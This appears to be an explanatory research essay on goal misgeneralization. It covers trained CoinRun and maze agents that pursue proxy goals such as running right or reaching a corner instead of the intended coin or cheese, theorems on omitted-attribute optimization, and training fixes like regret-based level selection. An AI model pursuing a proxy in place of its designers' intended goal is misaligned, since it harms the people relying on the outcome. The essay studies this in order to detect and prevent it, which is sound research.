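Goals that omit something valued provide another test of the premise. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with limited resources and several valued attributes, only some of which the learned utility covers. They prove that if optimization settles at some state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute could go any lower, reducing it would free resources for the attributes the utility covers.

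Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, but the system optimizes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none can fall below 0. True utility, the sum of the four amounts, starts at 16. If the system shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, true utility rises to 20 when all four amounts are 5, then falls to 14.1 when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the other two reach 0.

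The goal with the omission therefore helps at first and then does harm, without a sudden break at the turning point. The decline looks more abrupt near the end if true utility is plotted against the system's own score. Raising that score from 10 to 12 lowers true utility by about 0.5, while the last increase, from 14 to 14.14, lowers it by about 1.9. So changing the horizontal axis can make a curve look steeper even when the system and its path stay the same.

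Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that omitting attributes can be harmless near the starting point. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of resources. Optimizing a learned utility made up of the most sensitive attributes increases true utility at first, as long as the system doesn't waste resources. In the worked case, revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity of 0.5, and the other two start at about 0.07. Revenue and engagement are therefore the right attributes to include until all four sensitivities are equal, and a short test before then would have given a correct and encouraging result.

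Their best-known theorem is more pessimistic. It applies when changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Leaving attributes out of the goal can then push true utility below any level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Langosco and colleagues cite the paper when they warn that an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states.

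In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that the condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the minimum of an omitted attribute may not be very low. In Neth's example, the designers value happiness plus beauty, but the system maximizes happiness alone and always ends with a true utility of about 4.25. That is a loss if it starts with 3 units of each, for a true utility of 6, but a gain if it starts with 2 units of each, for a true utility of 4. The best attainable value is about 6.6, so the system falls well short in both cases, but only the first would appear as a decline.

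The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility with a lower limit. Neth thinks proxies can clearly fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. In the coin and cheese games, return can't fall below zero, so the theorem about unlimited loss doesn't apply, but agents can still miss every coin.

Neth also distinguishes between goals that omit attributes, goals that give them the wrong weights, and goals based on something merely correlated with what matters. Reaching the end of the level in CoinRun is a goal of the third kind, so the theorems about omission or wrong weights apply to it only indirectly. Those theorems also vary how hard a system optimizes or how wrong its utility is, rather than displacement.

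Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a reason to treat capability as a separate variable. They study systems that optimize a fixed, imperfect objective about outcomes. Under their conditions, random or simple behavior is safe, and catastrophe requires great competence. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller will probably fall over, while a superintelligent one with an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world to satisfy it. They also prove that limiting capability to the right degree can produce valuable outcomes, and they note that most known cases of systems exploiting a flawed reward have been benign. A displacement test holds the agent's capability fixed, so its result may not carry over to a more capable agent with the same goal.

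Skill can even change the shape of the curve. In Model A, if training makes the agent better at stopping where it intends to, so that s falls from 1 to 0.2, the pure proxy's success falls from 0.99 to 0.01 between d = 0.5 and d = 1.5, instead of from 0.62 to 0.30. The slightly biased agent's success changes in the same way between d = 2.5 and d = 7.5. Better control has made both gradual declines nearly sudden, although neither agent's goal has changed.

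## Randomizing the coin in a share of CoinRun training levels

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) reported the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in trained agents, along with the earliest experiment on the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. The researchers trained several CoinRun agents, each with a different share of these levels, and put the coin at the right-hand end in the rest. They then tested all the agents on levels where the coin was always placed randomly. The 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues is a revised version with a redrawn graph of the results.

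### Agents, levels and outcomes

The agents learned by proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that keeps each update to the policy small. Each agent was a neural network that received only the current screen as an image, so it could not remember a coin it had passed. The default training run lasted 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels. If the series followed that default, a 2% share meant about 2,000 levels with a randomly placed coin.

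Koch and colleagues list coin randomization in 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of training levels, and the horizontal axis of the 2022 graph extends to 20%. These experiments vary how often the coin's position is randomized, whereas the CoinRun experiment by Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level.

The researchers counted capability failures (dying or getting stuck) and goal misgeneralization (reaching the end without the coin). In the 2021 version of the paper, both counts come from levels with randomly placed coins, so the two failure rates and the success rate should add up to 100%. In the 2022 version, only the goal misgeneralization rate comes from the randomized test levels. The capability failures come from the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end, so subtracting the two rates in the 2022 graph from 100% doesn't give how often agents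 got the coin.

The test is also hardest for the agent at a share of 0%, which has never seen a coin away from the end of a level. All the other agents have trained on some levels like those in the test, so Langosco and colleagues exempt this experiment from their rule that agents never see the test environment during training. Above 0%, the graph measures how well agents learn from rare examples.

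### The effect of a 2% share

Langosco and colleagues report that generalization is "greatly improved" when just 2% of training levels have randomly placed coins, and that more randomization helps further. Both versions of the paper show the failure rates only in plots. The results also appeared in a forum post by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. A commenter there, adamShimi, read the graph as showing that 2% randomization cut goal misgeneralization to a third, but this is only a rough estimate.

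Randomizing the coin in only 2% of levels may have such a large effect partly because levels with a missed coin can last much longer than others. Reaching the wall doesn't end a level, so an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level until the limit of 1,000 time steps. An agent that runs past the coin in 40% of the randomized levels misses it in only 0.8% of all training levels, but if other levels take about 100 steps each, that 0.8% would take up about 7.5% of all training steps. During that time, the agent still tries some actions at random, and if it gets back to the coin by chance, training reinforces what it did. Nobody has measured how much this contributes, but it is a reason not to expect 2% to be enough in a game where reaching the wrong target ends the episode.

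AdamShimi also asked whether the randomized levels were spread through training or grouped at the start or end. This could matter because an agent that saw them only at the end would already have a strong habit of running right. The 2022 graph labels its horizontal axis as the probability that a level has a randomized coin, which suggests that the randomized levels were spread throughout training.

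### The invisible-coin baseline

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so an experimenter needs to know how often that happens before judging whether an agent is pursuing coins. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would pick up a coin that was invisible to it and plotted the corresponding failure rate as a baseline.

Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end had a lower rate of goal misgeneralization than this baseline, which suggests that seeing the coin somewhat affected its behavior. If so, the agent in the standard example of a proxy goal does not pursue only the proxy. In the corridor models, it would resemble an agent that occasionally chooses the target over the old position, or one whose pull toward the old position is slightly less than complete.

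However, the gap could also come from how the baseline counts deaths, which the paper doesn't specify. Suppose an agent ignores the coin. In 100 test levels, it dies before reaching the coin in 10, touches the coin by accident in 50, and reaches the end without it in 40. Its goal misgeneralization rate is 40%. If the baseline is the share of levels in which the agent fails to touch an invisible coin, it includes the deaths and comes to 50%. The agent would then appear to beat the baseline by ten percentage points even though it ignores the coin.

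A cleaner comparison would be to run the same agent through each level twice, once with the coin visible and once with it hidden, and record whether the character passed through the coin's position. Any consistent difference would come from seeing the coin. In a displacement experiment, this comparison would have to be repeated at every distance, because the chance of an accidental pickup depends on where the coin is.

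Some separate evidence suggests that a CoinRun network can respond to the coin without pursuing it. jbkjr and Langosco examined the features of a published CoinRun agent, which are the image patterns that parts of its network respond to. On ordinary levels, one feature appeared to detect coins. On levels with randomly placed coins, several features combined coins with buzzsaws or colored ground. They concluded that the network seemed sensitive to the coin in some way, but they couldn't tell how. Jacob Hilton pointed out in a comment that the agent had been trained on the original CoinRun and tested on a version with slightly different graphics, so the coin's position wasn't the only change.

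### A check with a simpler baseline

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the basic experiment without randomizing the coin's position in training. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels.

The baseline was an untrained program that randomly chose between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels, so the trained agent's advantage was only 3.63 percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues consider it plausible that the agent gained this advantage just by being better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level they watched, the agent jumped repeatedly against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

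The 3.63-point difference is too large to be explained by chance variation in the levels. If both players attempted 50,000 levels, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points, so the observed difference is more than eleven standard errors. But this calculation covers only variation between levels. An agent trained with a different seed might have had a larger or smaller advantage.

Better survival could easily account for the whole difference. If both players are equally likely to touch the coin once they get as far as its position, the trained agent needs to get that far only about 6.5% more often than the baseline, for example in 85% of levels instead of 80%. Armstrong and colleagues don't report survival rates, so their results are consistent with either a slight attraction to the coin or none.

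A random right-mover differs from a trained agent in both skill and response to the coin. An invisible-coin baseline can hold skill constant if the same agent plays both versions and deaths count in the same way. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the one in the 2022 graph. They add that one of the 2022 paper's researchers attributed this to the different baseline and agreed that Armstrong and colleagues' scoring method was reasonable. Because the baselines differ, the 59.13% figure shouldn't be used to fill in the missing number at the left-hand end of the 2022 graph.

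Their experiment does help show how high a coin-seeking agent might score. They tested an agent trained with their proprietary algorithm, which used unrewarded test levels to produce two candidate goals, getting the coin and going right. A person selected the coin, and after further training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. In the level where the standard agent stayed at the wall, this agent went back for the coin.

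The scores for running right at random and for deliberately seeking the coin therefore differed by about 16 points. A success rate of 59% is much closer to the score of a program that never looks for the coin, so it doesn't show that the agent pursues the coin more often than not.

### More randomization and more capability failures

AdamShimi also noticed in the 2021 graph that capability failures became more frequent as the share of randomized levels increased. He suggested there might be a range in which agents have learned that the task requires more than running right, but aren't yet skilled enough to do it. He asked how an experiment could test this, but neither jbkjr nor Langosco replied in the comments.

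The increase matters for reading the main result, because an agent that dies more often has fewer chances to reach the end without the coin. Suppose one agent dies or gets stuck in 10 of 100 test levels, gets the coin in 45 and misses it in 45. A second agent dies or gets stuck in 30, gets the coin in 35 and misses it in 35. The goal misgeneralization rate is 45% for the first agent and 35% for the second, only because the second dies or gets stuck more often. Dividing the misses by the number of levels without a capability failure removes this difference and gives 50% for both.

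A threefold reduction in goal misgeneralization is probably too large to come from deaths alone. If surviving agents kept missing the coin at the same rate, the survival rate would have to fall to a third of its earlier value. But a smaller change further along the graph could easily come from both better goals and worse survival.

One way to test adamShimi's suggestion is to run every agent twice on the same level layouts, once with the coin at the end and once with it in a random place. If agents die because they take difficult routes to unfamiliar coin positions, the extra deaths should mostly disappear when the coin is at the end. If they die just as often with the coin at the end, randomization has probably made them worse at the game in general. The 2022 version takes a step toward this comparison by counting capability failures on the training levels, but it leaves out the deaths on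 randomized levels.

Some apparent capability failures may also result from the wrong goal. In one level from Armstrong and colleagues, the coin was at the edge of a platform with monsters just beyond it. The coin-seeking agent went straight to the coin and finished the level without having to get past the monsters. The standard agent stayed stuck on the left because running right meant getting past them, though getting stuck would normally count as a lack of skill.

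### The gap between 0% and 1%

The tested training shares are too far apart to establish whether the sharp improvement at low shares is a threshold. Suppose the goal misgeneralization rate falls from 60% at a share of 0% to 20% at 2%. At 1%, the rate would be 40% if the decline were a straight line, 60% if the rate dropped suddenly between 1% and 2%, and 20% if it dropped suddenly below 1%.

The agent trained at 1% can therefore help us distinguish some of these shapes. But we can't use it to tell a sudden drop at 0.05% (50 levels out of 100,000) from a steep but smooth decline that is complete by 1%. That would require agents trained at several shares below 1%, such as 0.01%, 0.03%, 0.1% and 0.3%.

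It would also take several runs at each share, because an average can hide runs that learned different goals. Langosco and colleagues describe the behavior in their experiments as consistent across ten seeds, but the graph's caption doesn't give the number of seeds behind each point or how much results varied between seeds.

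## Varying the share of distinguishing levels in mazes

The smallest nonzero share of distinguishing levels in the CoinRun training series was 1%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested shares as low as a thousandth of that in three maze games. With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy goal until the share reached about 1% in one game and about 10% in the other two. Changing the agent's input, the length of training or how training levels were selected moved the threshold, even though the intended and proxy goals stayed the same.

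### When a proxy goal is good enough for training

The paper calls the move from a low share of distinguishing levels in training, α, to a higher share in testing, β, a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*. In distinguishing levels, a policy that pursues the proxy optimally can fall more than C short of the best intended return. In all other levels, such a policy also achieves the best intended return, so training there can never penalize the proxy.

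Training rarely finds the best possible policy. The paper's first theorem assumes only that it finds some policy whose average return in training is within a tolerance, ε, of the best. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the theorem states that if α is at most ε, at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy goal and loses more than β·C on average in testing. The proof constructs such a policy and adds up its losses:

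- In every level, the policy does what is optimal for the proxy. In distinguishing levels, it follows a version that falls more than C short of the best intended return.
- In non-distinguishing levels, it loses nothing, by definition.
- In distinguishing levels, it loses at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1.
- Its average loss in training is therefore at most (1 − α)·0 + α·1 = α, which is within the tolerance whenever α is at most ε.

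A loss of 1 in every distinguishing level is the worst case. In the maze where the cheese is usually in the corner, about 7% of levels with randomly placed cheese are unsolvable, so the mouse has nothing to lose there, and a mouse that runs to the corner sometimes bumps into the cheese on the way. If it did so in 15% of the solvable levels, its average loss would be about 0.93 × 0.85 = 0.79. Let L be the average loss per distinguishing level. The proxy policy then loses α·L in training, which is within the tolerance as long as α is no larger than

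α* = ε/L.

With ε = 0.01 and L = 0.8, α* is 1.25%. Halving the tolerance ε or doubling the loss L from each mistake would halve α*.

Similar arithmetic limits how badly a policy can do in distinguishing levels above α*. If its average training loss is at most ε, its average loss in those levels can't exceed ε/α. With ε = 0.01, that limit is 0.4 when α is 2.5%, 0.2 when α is 5% and 0.1 when α is 10%. The same limit applies to test levels if they come from the same generator, as they do in these experiments. The limit falls gradually as distinguishing levels become more common, so this argument doesn't imply a sudden jump at α*.

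The theorem also doesn't predict what an agent will do below α*. A policy that goes for the cheese in every level is within the tolerance too, since it loses nothing. Training may find either policy, depending on the *inductive bias* of the network and training method, meaning their tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave inductive bias out of the theorem and state that they characterize only the possibility of goal misgeneralization, so finding out whether it happens takes an experiment.

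### Three games on one grid

All three games use a 13-by-13 grid in which each square has a 25% chance of becoming a wall. The agent receives the whole maze as a stack of grids of zeros and ones, called *channels*. One channel marks the walls, another marks the mouse, and the rest mark the objects.

In the corner maze, an episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or after 128 steps, so a mouse that visits the corner first can still reach the cheese.

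In the dish maze, the cheese sits on a dish at a random place, except in distinguishing levels, where the cheese and the dish are in separately chosen places. The proxy goal is to reach the dish. Reaching either object ends the episode, so a mouse that reaches the dish first in a distinguishing level cannot then reach the cheese.

In the game with keys and chests, the mouse can open at most three chests in any level, because ordinary levels have only three keys and distinguishing levels have only three chests. In distinguishing levels, the proxy goal of collecting keys leads the mouse on long detours for keys it can't use. The division between the two types of level is only approximate, because even when keys are scarce, the best route sometimes depends on whether the mouse values the next key or the next chest. Ordinary levels may therefore penalize the proxy slightly.

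The researchers used proximal policy optimization, the method used in CoinRun, to train agents whose networks had no memory. For ordinary training, they used *domain randomization*, which draws a new batch of levels from the same mixture for each training cycle. They tested every agent on 256 distinguishing levels, with 512 steps in each.

Between 0.001% and 10%, each training share was about three times the previous one. The score of agents trained only on distinguishing levels is the highest one can expect on the test. It is below the theoretical maximum because some test levels are unsolvable.

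### Where ordinary training succeeded

At low shares, ordinary training produced agents that scored well on ordinary levels and poorly on distinguishing ones. The table gives the approximate share at which this stopped and the number of distinguishing levels it represents.

| Game | Proxy goal | Seeds | Training steps | Share at which ordinary training succeeded | Distinguishing levels drawn at that share |
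|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | 8 | 200 million | About 10% | About 156,000 |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | 3 | 200 million | About 1% | About 15,600 |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | 5 | 400 million | About 10% | About 312,000 |

The last column assumes about 1.56 million level draws per 200 million steps. At a share of 1%, a batch of 256 levels contains between two and three distinguishing levels on average. At 0.001%, only about one batch in 390 contains any, and the network goes through roughly 7,800 updates between such batches.

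A small share of distinguishing levels is not always enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that a 2% share prevented it in CoinRun, which is stronger than the original claim of "greatly improved" generalization. Even a 3% share was not enough in the corner maze. The difference is larger in numbers of levels. A 2% share in CoinRun was probably about 2,000 distinguishing levels, which the agents could encounter repeatedly, and the corner maze took about 78 times as many.

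One possible reason is that a CoinRun agent that missed the coin could stay in the level until the time limit, which gave rare levels extra weight in training. In the mazes, every sampled level gets 128 steps whatever the mouse does, so α is the share of training steps as well as the share of levels. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the dish maze has no extra weighting either and needed only about 1% distinguishing levels.

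The difference between the corner and dish mazes is also hard to explain with the theorem's tolerance alone. Suppose an agent in the corner maze still lost 0.8 per distinguishing level at a share of 3%. Its average training return would be 0.024 below the best possible, and training would have tolerated that shortfall. In the dish maze at 1%, the same loss per level would lower the average by only 0.008, yet training corrected the proxy. No single value of ε fits both results, even though the algorithm and number of steps were the same in both mazes. Inductive bias probably differed between the two games.

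### How sharp the published curves are

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a threshold below which performance falls, but their horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in α takes up the same width. This can make a steady improvement look like a late jump. Suppose test return rose in a straight line from 0.10 at a share of 0% to 0.90 at 10%. It would be 0.11 at 0.1%, 0.18 at 1% and 0.34 at 3%. On the logarithmic axis, the curve would look nearly flat for most of its width, and 70% of the rise would come between 3% and 10%.

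A logarithmic axis is still a sensible choice for a range from 0.001% to 10%, because a linear one would squeeze the small shares against the left edge. But determining whether the change in the corner maze is abrupt would require agents at shares such as 4%, 5%, 6% and 8%, and a look at individual runs, since the published curves are averages over seeds.

### Ruling out lost skill

A low score on distinguishing levels could mean that the mouse went to the wrong place or got lost in an unfamiliar type of maze. To tell these apart, Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored the trained agents a second time, using the proxy goal. In the corner maze, a mouse earned 1 the first time it reached the corner, and in the dish maze, it earned 1 for reaching the dish. They never used this *proxy return* for training.

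The two returns together separate the possible failures:

| Intended return on distinguishing levels | Proxy return on the same levels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The agent pursues the intended goal |
| Low | High | The agent pursues the proxy goal |
| Low | Low | The agent has lost the skill to reach either target, or pursues a goal nobody has named |
| High | High | The agent reaches both targets, which is possible in the corner maze but not in a dish maze with separate objects |

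Proxy return was high where intended return was low, and the two moved in opposite directions as α changed. The agents also kept high returns on non-distinguishing levels in the corner and dish mazes at every share. Both results make it unlikely that the low intended returns came from an inability to navigate the mazes.

The dish maze gives the most complete record of outcomes. When the cheese and dish are separate, each episode ends with the mouse at the cheese, at the dish, or at neither, so subtracting the first two rates from 100% shows how often it reaches neither. Some of those failures would occur in levels where walls block the way to both objects.

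In the corner maze, proxy return can slightly overstate a mouse's pull toward the corner, because a mouse heading for the cheese may pass through the corner on the way. The researchers could have estimated how often this happens by measuring the proxy return of the agents trained entirely on distinguishing levels. Any proxy return above theirs would be evidence of a pull toward the corner.

For keys and chests, where the proxy goal is harder to define, the researchers instead recorded how many keys the mouse was carrying on average. At most three chests are reachable in a distinguishing level, so carrying more than three keys suggests that the mouse is collecting keys it can't use. This game also had the one exception to the high scores on ordinary levels. Agents trained only on levels with many keys and few chests did worse when keys were scarce and chests were plentiful, because removing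 the ordinary levels from training had created a distribution shift in the opposite direction.

### More channels for the dish

The cheese and the dish are nearly interchangeable in the dish maze. Each occupies one square, and in ordinary levels it is always the same square. To break this symmetry, Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish's position in six identical channels and the cheese's in only one. The five extra channels add no information, but they make the dish easier to learn about.

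A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each channel by a weight and adds up the results, with all weights starting at zero. While the cheese is on the dish, the seven channels carry identical values, so each update changes all seven weights by the same amount. The unit's response to the dish, which has six channels, therefore grows six times as fast as its response to the cheese, which has one. When the two objects separate, six-sevenths of the combined response goes to the dish. That share would be 96% with 24 dish channels and half with one. Real networks have many layers and random starting weights, so this is only a rough guide.

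In a further experiment, the researchers gave the dish 1, 3, 6, 12 or 24 channels and trained agents at four shares of distinguishing levels between 0.03% and 1%, with three seeds each. With one channel, ordinary training was "somewhat robust" to goal misgeneralization even at small shares. With more channels, ordinary training was significantly more likely to produce agents that went for the dish.

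Only the format of the input differed in this experiment. The mouse earned the same reward for the same cheese, the proxy goal was the same dish, and each comparison used the same share of distinguishing levels. A threshold found at 1% in the dish maze would therefore depend on how the network receives the maze as well as on the goals. Two experiments with the same goals but different screens or sensors could easily produce different thresholds.

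### Longer training

Longer training also moved the threshold in the dish maze, but not by much. The researchers extended ordinary training from 200 million steps to 1,500 million and tested the agents every 100 million steps. At a share of 0.1%, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the first 200 million steps. At lower shares, further training brought diminishing returns.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues connect this to their theorem. Longer training should bring the agent closer to the best possible return. This reduces ε, which in turn lowers the share of distinguishing levels at which the proxy is still good enough.

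A simpler explanation is that agents need to see a certain number of distinguishing levels, whatever their share. In 200 million steps, a 1% share supplies about 15,600 of these levels, which was enough, while a 0.1% share supplies about 1,560, which was not. The agents trained at 0.1% had improved by 1,500 million steps, after about 11,700 distinguishing levels. At 0.01%, a run of that length supplies only about 1,170, fewer than the 0.1% agents had seen while they were still failing. The poor results at low shares are therefore what a fixed requirement of several thousand levels would produce.

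An experimenter could separate the two explanations by training one agent at 1% for 200 million steps and another at 0.1% for 2,000 million. Both would see about 15,600 distinguishing levels. If the second agent still went for the dish, the number of distinguishing levels could not fully explain its behavior, and the many ordinary levels between them would probably be reinforcing the proxy. At the reported speed of about 40 minutes per 200 million steps, the longer run would take under seven hours.

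### Training on high-regret levels

Changing how training selects levels moved the threshold the most. *Regret* is the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent gets. If a mouse runs to the corner, its regret is almost 0 when the cheese is there, and close to 1 when the cheese is within easy reach somewhere else and the mouse ignores it.

Ordinary training maximizes average return, which a rare mistake barely reduces. With L = 0.8 and α = 0.1%, pursuing the proxy lowers average return by 0.0008. The alternative, *minimax expected regret*, minimizes the agent's expected regret on the worst possible mixture of levels. For a corner-seeking mouse, that mixture consists entirely of levels where the cheese is not in the corner, so the same behavior produces an expected regret of at least 0.8.

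The paper's second theorem states that if a policy is within ε of the best on this objective, its average return is within ε of the best possible on any test distribution drawn from the same set of levels. The proof has three steps:

- Because the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level. Its regret is zero on any mixture, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero.
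- A policy within ε of that minimum has an expected regret of at most ε on the worst mixture.
- The test mixture can't be worse than the worst one, so the policy's expected regret there is also at most ε.

This bound doesn't depend on the training share, so in theory the threshold disappears. Nobody has to name the proxy in advance, because any goal that does badly somewhere will produce high regret there. The result holds only if training can include the levels where the two goals differ and the reward is correct in those levels.

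It also matters whether the agent can see the whole level. Suppose that in some levels the cheese is hidden to the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse has time to search only one side. No policy can guarantee an expected regret below 0.5 in both cases. A policy that also loses 0.4 in every ordinary distinguishing level would still be optimal on the worst-case objective, because 0.4 is less than the unavoidable 0.5. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how this affects training. Once the agent reaches its regret bound on all levels, the program that selects levels will choose only those where regret can't fall any further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest refining the objective along similar lines, but their own mazes are fully visible.

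Methods for doing this belong to *unsupervised environment design*, which *PACE* (2026) describes as adjusting the mix of levels while the agent learns, so that it will cope with a wide range of environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such methods.

*Robust prioritized level replay* keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It draws new levels from the ordinary mixture, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps the levels with the highest estimates. The agent then trains only on levels from the store. A distinguishing level that would appear once in ordinary training can be replayed many times, but only after the generator has produced it.

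*ACCEL* does the same and also makes edited copies of stored levels. In the main experiments, each copy had twelve random edits to things such as the walls or the mouse's starting square. The edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so in the corner maze the cheese stayed where it was. One level with displaced cheese could therefore produce many more such levels.

### How far the threshold moved

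In the corner maze, every version of these methods succeeded at a share of 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The best version combined ACCEL with exact calculations of regret. It avoided goal misgeneralization in all three games at every share above zero, even at 0.001%, where the generator produced only about 16 distinguishing levels in the corner maze.

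Each method had a threshold in at least some conditions, unlike the idealized objective in the theorem. The store can hold a distinguishing level only after one appears, and the share of such levels in the store fell as α fell. The researchers tested other kinds of edits and confirmed that access to these levels was the problem. Results got worse when edits usually turned distinguishing levels back into ordinary ones. When edits could place the cheese anywhere regardless of α, the store filled with distinguishing levels and the agent learned the intended goal even at α = 0.

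For these methods, α describes the levels the generator produces, which can differ from the levels the agent trains on. A corner-maze agent with a nominal share of 1% might spend much more than 1% of its training on distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues plot the selected share and the test scores in separate graphs. Plotting test scores against the selected share would show how much the methods' curves still differ. If the curves lined up, the agents would need about the same exposure to distinguishing levels under every method, and the methods would differ only in how efficiently they provided it.

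Selecting for regret also differs from selecting for difficulty. When the researchers instead chose the levels where the agent's return was lowest, the store quickly filled with levels that no agent could solve. In the corner maze, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable for most values of α, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels from the generator. Agents trained this way did badly even with the cheese in the corner, so they failed because they lacked capability. Selecting for regret avoids this problem because the best possible return in an unsolvable level is zero, so an agent that fails there has no regret.

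### When the regret estimate is wrong

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return, which a program can work out in the mazes by finding shortest paths. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy, so practical methods estimate it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one such estimate, the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level minus its current average return there.

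This estimate worked reasonably well in the corner and dish mazes but failed in keys and chests, where ACCEL with the estimate did worse than ordinary training. The researchers attribute the failure to the scarcity of chests in distinguishing levels. An agent is unlikely to get a high return there by chance, so its highest recorded return stays low and the estimate misses most of the regret.

This can reverse the ranking of two levels. Suppose the best possible return is about 3 in both. In a distinguishing level, the agent averages 1.5 and its highest return so far is 2, so its estimated regret is 0.5 although its true regret is 1.5. In an ordinary level with plenty of chests, it averages 2 and its highest return so far is 3, so its estimated and true regret are both 1. The method would keep the ordinary level and discard the distinguishing one. ACCEL would then make the mistake worse by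 filling the store with edited copies of the ordinary level, which may be why its extra flexibility became a disadvantage.

Replacing the estimate with the exact calculation removed the failure, even though the game, goals and method of editing levels stayed the same. The main problem was that the training method failed to identify the levels that would correct the key-collecting proxy. The training-share curve alone could wrongly suggest that the proxy itself is unusually hard to correct.

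Some newer methods for selecting training levels use criteria other than regret. *Dreaming in Code* selects levels by *learnability*, which favors levels that the agent sometimes solves but hasn't mastered. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied this criterion in the context of goal misgeneralization. It might work poorly against a strong proxy. A mouse that always runs to the corner never gets cheese that is off its route, so those levels would have a success rate of zero and rank as unlearnable, even though their regret is high. Levels where the mouse occasionally bumps into the cheese would rank higher and might be enough to start correcting the goal.

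Testing this in the corner maze would take little work, because the ordinary and regret-based curves already exist for comparison. *jaxgmg*, a public code library for studying goal misgeneralization, provides environments and training baselines that could serve as a starting point, though its developers describe it as a work in progress.

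## Moving the target by degrees

In their main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied how often the cheese moved but not how far, because displaced cheese could land on any open square. Other experiments vary the distance, either by widening the region where the target appears in training or by moving the target after training. In one well-studied maze network, training with the cheese within a few squares of the corner was enough to make the mouse seek cheese across most of the maze, though less reliably as the cheese got farther from the corner.

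### Widening the region where the cheese appears

When Langosco and colleagues widened the corner region where cheese could appear during training from size 1 to size 16, their agents did better when tested with cheese placed anywhere in the maze. But they kept using location as a proxy "until the region is quite large". The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because running to the corner no longer guarantees a reward once the cheese can appear elsewhere during training.

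Part of the improvement may arise because the test positions include those inside the training region. Suppose an agent always got cheese inside its training region and never got cheese outside it. Ignoring walls, its success rate in the largest mazes, which fill a 25-by-25 grid, would be 0.2% with a training region of size 1, 4% at size 5, 16% at size 10 and 41% at size 16. The curve would rise even though no agent had learned to look for cheese in new places. Scoring only the levels with cheese outside the training region would remove this effect.

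Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* for one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. They had 15 networks, one for each region size from 1 to 15, and concentrated on the one for size 5. They ran it once in each of 10,000 random mazes, starting from the bottom-left corner. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese was outside the top-right 5 × 5 region and the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separated at some square, which they call the *decision square*.

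The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. A 5 × 5 region is 4% of the full grid, so what the network learned applied far beyond its training positions. The networks for sizes 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the 5 × 5 corner.

Most of the change may therefore happen in the narrow range between sizes 2 and 5. But there was only one network at each size, and Mini and colleagues don't give success rates for sizes 3 and 4. With different seeds, the network trained at size 2 might have pursued distant cheese, and the one trained at size 5 might not have.

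A region of a given size also covers a larger share of a small maze than of a large one. Some of the mazes are only 3 × 3 or 5 × 5, so a 5 × 5 region covers them entirely. The size-5 network was probably trained with cheese in every part of these small mazes, including squares close to its starting position. Its success with distant cheese in large mazes is still generalization, but its training was more varied than "cheese in the corner" suggests.

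### Coins in the last fifth of a level

Shah and colleagues got a stronger result in CoinRun. Their agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level and then reached coins anywhere in it. The scores are averages over ten seeds, with 1,000 test episodes per seed.

They also made the coin invisible and tested the agent that had trained with the coin always at the end. It earned nearly the same rewards as it did with a visible coin, which suggests that it got displaced coins only by bumping into them by accident. This control avoids the doubt about deaths that affected the baseline in the earlier CoinRun experiment.

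The two experiments' results appear to conflict on whether an agent trained this way responds to the coin, since the agent tested by Langosco and colleagues did slightly better than their baseline. But Shah and colleagues tested a different agent, using a network with memory, another reinforcement learning method and about 100 million training levels, compared with a default of 100,000 in the earlier work. The earlier agent may have been slightly drawn to the coin even if the later one was not.

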